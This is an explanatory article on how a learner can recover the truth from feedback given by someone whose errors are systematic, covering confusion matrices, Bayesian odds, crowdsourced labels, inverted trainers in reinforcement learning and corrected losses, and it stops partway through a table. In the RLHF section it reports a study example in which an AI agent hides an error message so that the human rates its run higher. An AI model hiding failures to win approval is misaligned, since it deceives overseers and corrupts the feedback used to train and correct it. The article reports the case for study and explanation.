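# Learning the truth from feedback by a person whose beliefs are systematically wrong

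## What is the problem, and what is a systematic error?

Learning from systematically mistaken feedback is a problem in statistics and machine learning. A learner, which may be a scientist, a statistical program or an AI system in training, has to work out a fact about the world or what a person wants, using evidence from someone whose errors follow a pattern. The usual remedy for an unreliable source is to collect more evidence. This works when the errors are random, because they tend to cancel out, but not when they are all in the same direction. A learner that knows the pattern can correct for it, and can then learn as much from someone who is always wrong as from someone who is always right.

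Suppose a person watches a screen that shows plastic blocks, each red or green, passing under a camera in another room. The screen is faulty and shows red blocks as green and green blocks as red. The person does not know this and honestly reports each colour to a learner that cannot see the blocks, so when a red block goes by, the learner receives the word "green". The example needs a screen because someone who had seen the two colours swapped from birth would have learned to use the words as everyone else does, and would call a ripe tomato "red". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia* traces this second case, known as the inverted spectrum, to John Locke.

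### The reporting rule

The *state* is the fact to be learned, here the true colour of a block. The *report* is what the person says about it. Reports are one kind of *feedback*, which is anything the person provides as evidence, including ratings, comparisons, corrections and demonstrations. The *reporting rule* is the probability of each report given each state. A *confusion matrix* shows this rule as a table, with a row for each true state and a column for each report. Here are the matrices for a person who always gets the colour right, a person who ignores the block and tosses a coin, and the person at the faulty screen.

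| Accurate reporter | Report "red" | Report "green" |
|---|---|---|
| Block is red | 1 | 0 |
| Block is green | 0 | 1 |

| Random reporter | Report "red" | Report "green" |
|---|---|---|
| Block is red | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Block is green | 0.5 | 0.5 |

| Inverting reporter | Report "red" | Report "green" |
|---|---|---|
| Block is red | 0 | 1 |
| Block is green | 1 | 0 |

Each row adds up to 1, since the person says one word or the other whatever the state. With two colours, two numbers are therefore enough to fix the whole table. These numbers can differ, since a person might recognise 95 per cent of red blocks but only 70 per cent of green ones. An *inversion* is a rule that always or nearly always swaps two answers, so the last table would still be an inversion if each 1 were 0.9 and each 0 were 0.1.

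Statisticians have used such tables for human labelling since the late 1970s, when Dawid and Skene published a model of annotators who make mistakes. Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024) call that model a milestone in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, where they put the true states in the columns instead of the rows. The model assumes that a person's error probabilities are the same for every item, and that different annotators err independently of one another once the true state is fixed. The faulty screen meets the first assumption because it swaps the colours of every block in the same way, but a person who confused the colours only in dim light would not meet it.

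### Bayes' rule in odds form

The reporting rule runs from state to report, while the learner has the report and needs the state. Bayes' rule makes the return journey. Orloff and Bloom (2022), in *Bayesian Updating*, give it in terms of odds, the ratio between the probabilities of two rival possibilities:

posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds

The prior odds are the odds before the report arrives, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The Bayes factor is the probability of the report if the block is red, divided by the probability of that report if the block is green. Both probabilities are in the same column of the confusion matrix.

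Suppose one block in four is red, so the prior odds of red are 1 to 3, and the person has a working screen but reports the wrong colour one time in ten, whatever the block's colour. The report "red" then has a Bayes factor of 0.9/0.1 = 9. The posterior odds of red are 9 × 1/3 = 3, or a probability of 0.75. Out of 400 blocks, 100 are red and 300 are green. The person says "red" for 90 of the red blocks and 30 of the green ones, so 90 of the 120 blocks they call red are red, which is again three quarters.

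A report of "red" is evidence for red if its Bayes factor is above 1, and evidence against red if the factor is below 1. When the reporter tosses a coin, the factor is 0.5/0.5 = 1, so the odds don't change. When the reporter swaps the colours nine times in ten, the factor is 1/9, so the report is evidence against red if the learner knows how often the reporter swaps.

Strong evidence can still leave a hypothesis improbable. Orloff and Bloom give the example of a screening test that is positive for 99 per cent of people with a disease and 2 per cent of people without it, in a population where 0.5 per cent have the disease. A positive result multiplies the odds that a person has the disease by about 50, but this raises them to only about 1 to 4.

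Each further report multiplies the odds again, if the reports are independent given the state. If the person with the working screen looks a second time and says "red" again, with a new and independent chance of error, the odds rise from 3:1 to 27:1.

### Random slips and systematic errors

The JCGM, the joint committee that maintains the international vocabulary of measurement, defines systematic error as the part of the error that stays constant, or varies predictably, when someone repeats the measurement. It defines random error as the part that varies unpredictably, which is generally assumed to average zero in the long run. A kitchen scale has a random error if its readings jump a few grams up or down, and a systematic error if it reads 50 grams too high. If a cook weighs the same flour a hundred times on the scale that reads too high, the average will still be 50 grams too high.

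Categories such as colours have no average, so the definition has to be adapted for them. The entry for *systematic examination error* in the terminology of the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry does this with an example in which the correct category is B. One set of 29 examinations yields B 8 times, C 9 times, D 8 times and E 4 times. Another set yields B 16 times, C 9 times and E 4 times. The wrong answers C and E make up the systematic error because they occur in both sets. D is not part of it because it occurs only in the first.

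Repeated reports reduce the effect of random slips, but they can make a learner more confident in a systematic error. If the person with the working screen inspects one block five times, slipping independently one time in ten, the majority of the five reports is right with probability 0.991, against 0.9 for a single report. With the faulty screen, the person might say "red" five times about a green block. A *trusting learner*, one that treats feedback as true apart from random slips, starts with odds of 1 to 3 for red and multiplies them by 9 after each report, reaching 19,683 to 1. A sixth report of "red" would raise the odds further. A *correcting learner* would interpret the five reports using a model of the person's systematic error.

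Asking about the same block repeatedly shows only how often the person says each word about it. Those frequencies are a row of the confusion matrix, but they do not show which row it is. Someone who says "red" nine times in ten may be looking at a red block on a good screen or at a green block on a bad one.

Astronomers ran into systematic human error early. In 1796 the Astronomer Royal, Nevil Maskelyne, dismissed an assistant whose timings of stars crossing a wire in the telescope differed from Maskelyne's own. Two decades later, Friedrich Bessel and an assistant timed the same stars at the Königsberg observatory, and Bessel's times were more than a second earlier. Astronomers came to call such a difference the "personal equation" and tried to measure it for each observer so they could subtract it.

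### False beliefs, swapped words and lies

Different causes can produce the same inverting matrix. The person at the faulty screen has a false belief about each block and reports it honestly. A second person might see the blocks correctly but have learned English from a bad phrasebook that swaps "red" and "green". A third might see the blocks correctly and know the right words but want to mislead. All three say "green" when a red block goes by, so a learner who has only their reports cannot tell them apart.

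The logician Raymond Smullyan built puzzles out of these possibilities. *An Impossible Asylum*, a paper about one of them, defines a person with inverted beliefs exactly: an insane inhabitant of Smullyan's asylum believes a proposition if and only if it is false. The University of Washington's *Homework on Logic and Parity* (2010) uses a version set in Transylvania, where some inhabitants also lie. Sane humans there tell the truth, insane humans say false things because they believe them, and sane vampires say false things in order to deceive. Insane vampires try to lie but tell the truth, because they believe it is false. In a more complicated puzzle, reprinted in Scientific American's *The Entertainer*, the Transylvanians also answer "bal" or "da", and the visitor does not know which word means yes.

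An odd number of reversals inverts the report and an even number leaves it accurate, because the inverting matrix multiplied by itself gives the accurate one. A false belief and a swapped vocabulary cancel in the same way. The philosopher Ned Block imagined an "Inverted Earth", also described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, where the sky is yellow and the inhabitants use "blue" to mean yellow. A visitor from Earth wearing colour-inverting lenses sees that sky as blue and calls it "blue", so conversation goes smoothly. Imperfect reversals don't cancel completely. If belief and speech each reverse the truth nine times in ten, independently, the report is right when both do so or neither does, which has probability 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82.

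As long as the reporting rule stays the same, a learner can infer the colour of the block without knowing why the reports are inverted. The cause determines whether the inversion would end with a repaired screen, a dictionary, or a change of motive. It matters far more when the feedback expresses what the person wants, because the learner can then mistake a false belief for an unusual preference.

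### Feedback about preferences

Much of the feedback that AI developers collect is like this. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare examples of an AI system's behaviour and say which they prefer. A program uses their choices to estimate how much they value each outcome, and further training steers the system towards outcomes with a high estimated value. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) lists ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude among the systems trained this way.

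The *reward* is the value that the person places on a state, and the *return* is the total value of a whole course of events. If R stands for the reward and a course of events passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, its return is

G = R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that can give later states less weight. The standard choice model then links returns to choices. It gives the probability that a person prefers course A to course B as

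P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(G(A) − G(B))))

The number b measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At b = 0 the person is equally likely to pick either option, and as b grows the person comes closer to picking the better one every time.

Suppose the person values each red block in a crate at 1 and each green block at 0, and has a working screen. With γ = 1, a robot that packs three red blocks earns a return of 3, and a robot that packs two red blocks and a green one earns 2, so the returns differ by 1. With b = 1, the person prefers the crate of three red blocks with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. With b = 5, the probability is about 0.993.

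The calculation also works backwards, and RLHF depends on that. If the person chooses the first crate 73 per cent of the time, the odds are 0.73/0.27, and the natural logarithm of those odds is about 1, which is the difference in return. With b known and unlimited comparisons, a learner can recover the difference in return between any two courses of events, but not the absolute returns, because adding 10 to every return would change none of the choices. Lang and colleagues point out that the missing constant doesn't matter, since the best way to act stays the same.

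In this model, all errors are random slips, which are more frequent when the two options are close in value. The model assumes that whoever gives the feedback knows the true states, so it can't represent a person who is mistaken about them. Lang and colleagues give a simple case in which this assumption fails. An AI agent tries to install graphics software, and the installation produces an error. In one run the error message appears on the screen, and in another the agent redirects the message out of sight. The person sees a clean log in the second run, believes that run went better and prefers it.

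There is experimental evidence that beliefs shape feedback in this way. In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) asked 211 people, most of them students, to help plan routes for a cartoon elf who had to reach a cookie without falling into holes. Everyone had the same goal, but participants were randomly told either that the ground was stable or that it was slippery near the edges. They chose between routes, dragged parts of a route elsewhere, or placed obstacles to stop the elf and force a new plan. In all three tasks, the "slippery" group favoured routes that suit slippery ground. The instructions' effect through participants' stated beliefs about slipping was about 0.59 standard deviations on maps that looked like grassland and 0.33 on maps that looked like ice. The instructions also had an effect that those stated beliefs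 did not account for. The size of the shift may be different for subtler misconceptions, or for people who can see the results of their advice, because these instructions were blunt and participants never found out whether a route worked.

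## What does a learner gain by correcting for a known inversion?

Suppose the faulty screen swaps red and green at random on nine looks in ten, and shows them correctly on the rest. A red block stops under the camera. The person looks at it ten times and says "green" nine times and "red" once. The learner starts with even odds between red and green.

A correcting learner that knows how the screen behaves gives the report "green" a probability of 0.9 if the block is red and 0.1 if it is green. Each of the nine "green" reports therefore multiplies the odds of red by 9, and the single "red" report divides them by 9, which leaves odds of 9⁸, or about 43 million, to 1 for red. A trusting learner that believes the person is right nine times in ten reaches the same odds for green. A learner that thinks the person is guessing keeps its original odds.

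| Learner | Assumed chance that a report is right | Effect of each "green" on the odds of red | Odds after ten reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting | 10% | multiplied by 9 | 43,046,721 to 1 for red |
| Trusting | 90% | divided by 9 | 43,046,721 to 1 for green |
| Thinks the person is guessing | 50% | none | 1 to 1 |

If a person who is right nine times in ten said "red" nine times and "green" once, the learner would reach the same odds as it does from the inverter's answers.

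The correcting learner doesn't need the exact error rate to get the colour right. If it believed that the screen swapped the colours on eight looks in ten, each "green" would multiply the odds of red by 4, and it would end at 4⁸, or 65,536, to 1 for red. If it believed the screen swapped them on 99 looks in 100, it would be far too confident but still right about the colour. It would get the colour wrong only if its estimate of the person's accuracy were on the wrong side of 50 per cent.

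### What repeated questions add

This arithmetic assumes that the ten reports are independent given the colour of the block, so a swap on one look doesn't change the chance of a swap on the next. Suppose instead that the fault lasts all day, and that the screen swaps the colours on nine days in ten. All ten reports from one day will then agree, and together they give no more evidence than one report. Ten reports of "green" should leave the learner at 9 to 1 for red. A learner that wrongly treated them as independent would reach 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, to 1, and would be that sure of the wrong colour on the one day in ten when the screen works.

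Repeated answers can also be partly independent. Suppose that after the first look, the person answers each later question by repeating the first answer with probability 0.8 and otherwise takes a fresh look. After a first "green", another "green" has probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98 if the block is red, and 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82 if it is green. Each repetition multiplies the odds of red by only 0.98/0.82, or about 1.2, so ten reports of "green" in a row give odds of about 45 to 1 that the block is red. Asking ten people instead of one wouldn't help if they all watched the same screen on the same day.

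### Why more reports make the trusting learner worse

The trusting learner has a wrong model of the person, and a theorem in statistics describes what more data does to such a learner. It uses the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how badly a hypothesis predicts what really happens. If each report z occurs with frequency q(z), and the hypothesis gives it probability p(z), the divergence is

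H(q, p) = Σ q(z) log( q(z) / p(z) )

where the sum runs over the possible reports. It is zero if the predicted probabilities match the real frequencies, and positive otherwise.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the beliefs of a learner with a wrong model end up confined to a particular set of hypotheses. As Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021) put the result in *Pathwise Concentration Bounds for Bayesian Beliefs*, if the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, belief concentrates around the hypotheses with the smallest divergence from that distribution. This happens because a hypothesis with a small divergence gives the data a high probability, and Bayes' rule shifts belief toward such hypotheses. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional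 Bayesian Statistics*, extended the result to much more complicated models.

For the red block, the real frequencies are 0.9 for "green" and 0.1 for "red". The trusting learner has two hypotheses. If the block is green, it expects to hear "green" with probability 0.9, which matches the real frequency, so the divergence is zero. If the block is red, it expects "green" with probability 0.1, and the divergence is

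0.9 log(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.9) = 0.8 log 9 ≈ 1.76

using natural logarithms. The odds of green against red grow exponentially with the gap between the two divergences, multiplied by the number of reports. After ten reports with these frequencies the odds are exp(17.6), which is 9⁸ again. After twenty they would be 9¹⁶.

The trusting learner is wrong about both the block and the person, but the two mistakes cancel out, so it correctly predicts how often the person will say each color. More reports about this block therefore can't reveal either mistake. If the person inverted eight times in ten, the learner would hear "red" somewhat more often than it expected, and neither hypothesis would fit exactly. The divergence would be about 0.04 for green and 1.36 for red, so the learner would still settle on green.

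Berk also showed that more than one hypothesis can survive, and that belief may then never settle. A trusting learner is in this position if its source chooses each report by tossing a coin, because red and green fit the reports equally badly. After 100 tosses, reports of one colour will typically outnumber reports of the other by about ten. The learner will then hold odds of around 3.5 billion to 1 in favour of a colour picked by chance, and those odds will eventually reverse if the tosses continue.

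### The lowest error rate a crowd allows

The symmetry between accurate and inverted reports holds for groups as well. Companies often pay many people online to label the same items, and then combine the labels. Gao, Lu and Zhou (2016), in *Exact Exponent in Optimal Rates for Crowdsourcing*, worked out the lowest error rate that any method of combining them can guarantee when the number of workers is large. They used Dawid and Skene's model and first assumed that the learner knows every worker's confusion matrix. In the simplest version there are two possible labels, and worker i is right with probability pᵢ whichever label is true. With m workers, the lowest error rate is roughly exp(−m × I), where

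I = −(1/m) Σ log( 2√(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) )

This formula depends on each worker's accuracy only through the product pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is the same for accuracies of 0.9 and 0.1, so the best achievable error rate is symmetric around an accuracy of 50 per cent. The next table applies the formula to crowds in which everyone has the same accuracy. Its worker counts are approximate because the formula is exact only in the limit of a large crowd.

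| Accuracy of each worker | I | Workers needed for a 1% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% or 10% | 0.511 | about 9 |
| 80% or 20% | 0.223 | about 21 |
| 60% or 40% | 0.020 | about 226 |
| 50% | 0 | no number is enough |

A worker who is right 10 per cent of the time is thus far more useful than one who is right 60 per cent of the time, provided the learner inverts the first worker's labels. A majority vote doesn't do that. If half the workers in a crowd are right 90 per cent of the time and the other half 10 per cent, their votes tend to cancel, and the majority is no better than a coin toss. A learner that knew which half each worker belonged to could do as well as if all of them were right 90 per cent of the time. Gao and colleagues also showed that, even without inverters, majority voting falls short of the optimum unless all workers are equally accurate, because it ignores the differences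 between them.

Subramanian, Rosales and colleagues (2016) found the same symmetry in *Evaluating Crowdsourcing Participants in the Absence of Ground-Truth*. They added artificial annotators to two sets of medical labels, one of them doctors' readings of mammograms. Each artificial annotator flipped the true label with a set probability. They scored how hard it was to predict an annotator's labels from everyone else's. Prediction was hardest at a flip rate of one half, and the score was symmetric around that rate.

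### Advise: correcting the advice given to a game-playing agent

The correction also works when the learner has to choose an action instead of naming a colour. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) introduced Advise, an algorithm for an agent that learns a game by *reinforcement learning*, which means trying actions and keeping those that lead to high scores. A human trainer watches and sometimes labels the agent's latest action "right" or "wrong".

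Earlier methods turned these labels into points, with a bonus for "right" and a penalty for "wrong". The best size for the bonus then depends on how reliable the trainer is. In one of Griffith and colleagues' tests, a bonus of 1,000 points sped up learning when 80 per cent of the labels were right, but slowed it drastically when 55 per cent were. Advise instead uses a label as evidence about which action is best, just as the learner in the first example uses the word "green" as evidence about a block.

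The algorithm needs one number about the trainer, the *consistency* C, which is the probability that a label is correct. For a given action in a given situation, let D be the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones. If the action was as likely as not to be the best one beforehand, the odds that it is the best are

C^D × (1 − C)^(−D)

or, equivalently, C/(1 − C) raised to the power D. This is Bayes' rule again. Each "right" multiplies the odds by C/(1 − C), and each "wrong" divides them by the same amount. If C is 0.9 and an action has three more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, the odds are 9³, or 729, to 1 that it is the best. If C is 0.5, the odds stay even whatever the labels.

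If C is below 0.5, then C/(1 − C) is less than 1, so a "right" label lowers the odds in favour of the action and a "wrong" label raises them. The formula therefore works for hostile or confused trainers without a special rule. With C at 0.1, nine "wrong" labels and one "right" label give D = −8 and odds of 9⁸ to 1 in favour of the action, the same as for the red block.

Suppose an agent can go in four directions and only left is best. A trainer with a consistency C of 0.2 has called left "wrong" twice and each of the other directions "right" once. The formula gives left a weight of (1/4)⁻² = 16 and each of the others a weight of 1/4. Dividing by the total gives left a probability of about 0.96. If the agent wrongly assumed that C was 0.8, left would have a weight of 1/16 and the others 4 each, and the probability of left would fall to about 0.005.

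Advise multiplies these probabilities by those the agent has learned from its own play, then divides by the total so they add up to 1. This is the right way to combine two sources that are independent given the best action. It also lets an agent with bad advice recover as its own scores accumulate.

Griffith and colleagues note that the labels will eventually be enough to identify the best actions, as long as the trainer keeps giving feedback and its consistency, C, is anything other than 0.5. They did not test an inverter, since their simulated trainers had consistencies of 0.55, 0.8 and 1. When they gave the algorithm a C of 0.55 for a trainer whose true value was 0.8, the agent learned little faster than without a trainer. Setting C to 1 for the same trainer made the agent learn faster in both games they tested, but they warn that too high a value can lead to poor play, especially if feedback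 is rare.

### Eight trainers and a game of Pac-Man

Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021) reported the experiment with inverters in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*. They extended Advise to several trainers by multiplying the probabilities from each one, which again assumes that the trainers err independently. The agent also estimated each trainer's C during play by comparing that trainer's labels with what it was learning from the game's own rewards.

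The game was a small version of Pac-Man on a five-by-five grid. The agent earned 500 points for eating all the food, lost 500 if a ghost caught it, gained 10 for each pellet and lost 1 for each step. The "humans" in the paper's title were simulated. Yamagata and colleagues trained a program until it always won, and used its choices as the correct answers. Each simulated trainer labeled about a fifth of the agent's moves, and each label was correct with probability C. The results are averages over 200 runs of 2,000 games each.

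The main test used eight trainers, with consistencies spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.9. The agent that estimated each trainer's consistency clearly did better than an agent that assumed 0.8 for everyone, and better than an agent with no trainers. Its estimates for all eight approached the true values.

The fixed value wastes much of the information in the labels. Suppose each of the eight trainers labels the best action once. If the learner uses their true consistencies, the labels multiply the odds of that action by about 71 on average (geometric mean). If it uses 0.8 for everyone, the factor is only about 3, and it is above 1 only because these trainers are right slightly more often than wrong, with an average consistency of 0.55.

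Yamagata and colleagues then gave the agent one trainer at a time. When the agent estimated C, it learned faster the further the trainer's consistency was from 0.5, and the trainers at 0.2 and 0.8 produced very similar results. The formula predicts this symmetry, which held even though the agent had to learn that the trainer at 0.2 was an inverter. When the agent instead assumed a C of 0.8 for each trainer, its performance suffered severely if that value was wrong. If the true value is 0.2, each label on the best action multiplies that action's odds by about 0.44 on average, so more comments push the agent further from good play.

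Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025), in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, changed the method in two ways. Their agent keeps a probability distribution over each trainer's consistency instead of a single estimate, so it can allow for its uncertainty when it has seen few labels. After a game, it also requests feedback on the moves where it is least sure which action was best.

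The first change was tested separately in Pac-Man, with true consistencies of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. An agent that always assumed 0.8 did badly whenever that was wrong, while an agent that estimated the consistency did well at all four values. The best result came from the agent that assumed 0.8 when the true value was 0.8. Knowing the consistency is therefore better than estimating it, because an agent learns more slowly while its estimate is still poor.

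Choosing which decisions to ask about helped most where a few decisions were critical, and made little difference in a taxi-driving game with many good routes. In a simulator of type 1 diabetes, an agent chose insulin doses with feedback from five simulated trainers, one of whom had a consistency of 0.3. A virtual adult's blood glucose was in the target range 60.6 per cent of the time with no feedback, 80.4 per cent with feedback on randomly chosen decisions and 88.6 per cent with feedback on the uncertain ones. For a virtual child the figures were 36.7, 49.5 and 54.4 per cent. These comparisons show that feedback from trainers of mixed reliability can help an agent that corrects for their differences, but they don't measure how much the correction itself helped, because the diabetes test included no agent that treated all the feedback as correct.

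All these simulated trainers fit the model perfectly. Each trainer's consistency is the same in every situation, and each errs independently of the others. A real trainer might give good advice about ghosts and bad advice about food, and a single C would average over the two.

### Inverting preferences

The same correction applies to comparisons between two courses of events. If b, the reliability number in the previous section's choice model, is negative, the person tends to pick the worse option, and does so more often as the difference in return grows. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, built a learner that gives each person such a number, which can be negative. The learner follows a person's choices if the number is positive, largely ignores them if it is near zero, and reverses them if it is negative.

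Tests of this correction used simulated robots and four simulated experts, three reliable and one who systematically preferred the worse option. Each expert judged different pairs, so the learner could not take a vote on each pair. In a task called Sweep-Into, the correcting learner succeeded about 85 per cent of the time, against 100 per cent for one trained on the true reward. A standard method that gives every expert equal weight stayed close to zero. A method designed to filter out wrong comparisons reached about half the correcting learner's success rate, since discarding the inverted answers also discards the information in them.

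An inverter can be more useful to a learner than someone who guesses. In a walking task with two reliable experts and two who chose at random, the robot scored 533 after 500 comparisons if the fifth expert was an inverter, and 263 if the fifth also chose at random. The advantage was smaller on average across the four mixtures where Hosseini and colleagues could compare an inverter with a guesser. It was absent in one of them and had disappeared by 3,000 comparisons.

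The learner had to work out which experts were inverting their preferences, and it could do so only while reliable experts outnumbered inverters. The inverters also had to be consistent. When an expert reversed a random quarter or half of its preferences, the learner gave it a value near zero or slightly above and made little use of its answers.

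## Which systematic errors can be undone, and which destroy information?

A learner can undo a swap of "red" and "green" because each word still goes with only one colour. But an error can be consistent and still destroy information. If someone always uses one word for both colours, even a learner that knows this rule perfectly cannot tell from the word which colour the person saw.

### Three ways to misname three colours

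Suppose the blocks are now red, green or blue. One reporter permutes the names, calling red blocks "green", green blocks "blue" and blue blocks "red". A second merges two colours, calling both red and green blocks "red", but names blue blocks correctly. A third chooses words at random, using the first reporter's word eight times in ten and each of the other two words one time in ten.

| Permuting reporter | Report "red" | Report "green" | Report "blue" |
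|---|---|---|---|
| Block is red | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Block is green | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Block is blue | 1 | 0 | 0 |

| Merging reporter | Report "red" | Report "green" | Report "blue" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block is red | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Block is green | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Block is blue | 0 | 0 | 1 |

| Permuting reporter who slips | Report "red" | Report "green" | Report "blue" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block is red | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
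| Block is green | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Block is blue | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Ibrahim and colleagues compare a person who labels items to a communication channel, with the true state going in and the label coming out. Engineers measure what gets through a channel by its *mutual information*, the average amount by which a report reduces uncertainty about the state. The unit is the bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If p(s) is the probability of state s, p(z|s) is the entry in the confusion matrix for report z, and p(z) is how often that report occurs overall, then

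I = Σ p(s) p(z|s) log₂( p(z|s) / p(z) )

where the sum runs over all pairs of state and report. If every report is equally common in every state, each logarithm is zero and the reports carry no information.

With two equally likely states and an error rate of e for both, the formula reduces to 1 − H(e), where

H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

A reporter who is wrong one time in ten conveys 0.53 bits per report, the same as one who is wrong nine times in ten. A reporter who is always wrong conveys a full bit, and one who guesses at random conveys nothing.

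With three equally likely colours, the learner needs log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, to identify a block. Here is how much information it gets from each reporter, assuming slips are independent.

| Reporter | One report | Two reports | Very many reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permuting | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits |
| Merging | 0.92 bits | 0.92 bits | 0.92 bits |
| Permuting, with slips | 0.66 bits | 1.01 bits | approaches 1.58 bits |

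A single report from the permuting reporter identifies the true colour. The merging reporter's first report also contains all the information that reporter can give, but when this person says "red", the Bayes factor for red against green is 1, so no number of further reports can separate the two colours. The first report from the reporter who slips is the least informative of the three, but two reports from this person are more informative than two from the merging reporter.

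Repairing a merger takes a different source of evidence. Suppose another person confuses green with blue and calls both "blue". The two people together identify every block, since only a green one gets "red" from the first and "blue" from the second. Without such a source, some loss may be unavoidable. van Rooyen and Williamson (2015), in *Learning in the Presence of Corruption*, show that if two states produce the same pattern of reports, and no single action is best in both, then no learning method can avoid regret in both. *SFBD-OMNI* (2025), a paper on restoring damaged data, gives an extreme case in which the damage turns every picture into the same white patch, so every possible collection of originals fits the evidence equally well. Feedback about preferences can also lose information this way, because a person's beliefs can make two different courses of events look the same.

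### Blackwell's ordering

A single report from the merging reporter carries more bits than one from the reporter who slips, but which reporter is more useful depends on the task. A learner that has to pick out the blue blocks should ask the merging reporter, who is never wrong about blue, but the reporter who slips is more useful for separating red from green.

In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell worked out when one source is at least as informative as another regardless of how they are used. Source A is at least as informative as source B if a learner could imitate B by altering A's reports, possibly at random, without looking at the blocks. If A and B also stand for the sources' confusion matrices, this means B = A × M, where M is another table of probabilities whose rows each add up to 1. Blackwell proved that this condition holds exactly when every learner does at least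 as well with A as with B, whatever its prior beliefs and the stakes.

A permuting reporter and an accurate one are equal in this ordering, because a learner can turn either one's reports into the other's by swapping words. Both rank above the merging reporter and the one who slips. Neither of those two ranks above the other, because a learner can't change the words in their reports to recover the merging reporter's lost difference between red and green, or to remove every mistake the other makes about blue.

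van Rooyen and Williamson (2018), in *A Theory of Learning with Corrupted Labels*, work in the framework that Blackwell helped to build. They measure a reporting rule by its *clarity*, the largest fraction of the difference between two populations that survives in the reports. Clarity is 1 for a permutation and 0 for someone who always gives the same answer. For two states with the same flip rate r, it is 1 − 2r, ignoring the sign. When one error follows another, the clarity of the combination is at most the product of the two. A false belief and a habit of speech that each reverse the truth nine times in ten have a clarity of 0.8 each and 0.64 together.

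However, clarity can't be used to detect a merger. The merging reporter above has a clarity of 1 because its reports fully preserve the difference between a crate of red blocks and a crate of blue ones.

### Correcting a proportion

Often a learner needs to know how many blocks are red, and not which ones. Suppose a person calls 10 per cent of red blocks and 80 per cent of green blocks "red", and says "red" for 45 per cent of a large batch. If θ is the true share of red blocks, the share of "red" reports should be

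0.1θ + 0.8(1 − θ) = 0.8 − 0.7θ

This equals 0.45 when θ is 0.5, so half the blocks are red. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the general formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

θ = (p − f) / (s − f)

Here p is the share of "red" reports, s is the probability of "red" for a red block, and f is the probability of "red" for a green block. The denominator, s − f, is known in statistics as Youden's J. It is 1 for a reporter who is always right, −1 for one who always swaps the colors, and 0 for one who ignores the block. In the example it is −0.7, and the numerator is also negative, so the ratio is positive.

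The formula magnifies errors in p because it divides them by J. If the 45 per cent is off by one percentage point, the estimate of θ is off by about 1.4 points. The formula can also give impossible answers. This person should say "red" for between 10 and 80 per cent of any large batch. If they said it for 90 per cent, the formula would put the proportion of red blocks at −14 per cent, and the learner would know that its confusion matrix was wrong.

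With three or more colours, correcting the reported proportions is harder than identifying a single block by repeated questions. A person might always get red and blue right but call green blocks "red" or "blue" with equal probability. A learner that asks about one block many times will recognise green, because only green blocks get both words. With one report per block, though, a crate of green blocks gives the same mix of reports as a crate that is half red and half blue, because the row of report probabilities for green is the average of the rows for red and blue.

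The learner can recover the proportions only if no row of the rule's matrix is a weighted combination of the others. Van Rooyen and Williamson call such a rule *reconstructible*, because a second matrix can undo the first. If the rule is a permutation, so is the second matrix, and the learner can use it to translate each report. If the rule includes random slips, the second matrix contains negative numbers, which can't be probabilities of replacing one word with another. The learner can then correct averages exactly but cannot restore each individual report.

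### Training a classifier on corrupted labels

Averages are enough to train a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories. Training adjusts the program to reduce its average *loss*, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, over many labelled examples. If someone labels photographs of blocks on a faulty screen, ordinary training will teach the classifier to repeat that person's errors.

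A remedy came in 2013 from Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, who looked for a corrected loss whose average over the corrupted labels equals the original loss on the true ones. Let L(y) be the loss of some prediction when the label is y, and L(−y) its loss when the label is the other colour. If each label flips with probability r, the corrected loss K has to satisfy two equations, one for each true colour:

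(1 − r)K(y) + rK(−y) = L(y)

(1 − r)K(−y) + rK(y) = L(−y)

Solving them gives

K(y) = [(1 − r)L(y) − rL(−y)] / (1 − 2r)

Suppose r = 0.9 and the loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The classifier correctly predicts "red" for a photograph of a red block. The label is "green" nine times in ten, and the corrected loss is then (0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 0)/(−0.8) = −0.125. The label is "red" one time in ten, and the corrected loss is then (0.1 × 0 − 0.9 × 1)/(−0.8) = 1.125. The average is 0.9 × (−0.125) + 0.1 × 1.125 = 0, the correct loss for a right answer. If the classifier wrongly predicts "green", the same calculation gives an average of 1.

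For this simple loss, the correction is again Rogan and Gladen's formula. If the classifier disagrees with a share m of the labels, its estimated error rate is (m − r)/(1 − 2r). A classifier that disagrees with 90 per cent of this person's labels therefore has an estimated error rate of zero.

At r = 0.5 the formula divides by zero, and no corrected loss can satisfy both equations because their left-hand sides are identical. Near 0.5 a solution exists, but the estimate varies widely from sample to sample because dividing by 1 − 2r multiplies its variance by 1/(1 − 2r)².

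| Flip rate r | Variance multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 0.1 or 0.9 | about 1.6 |
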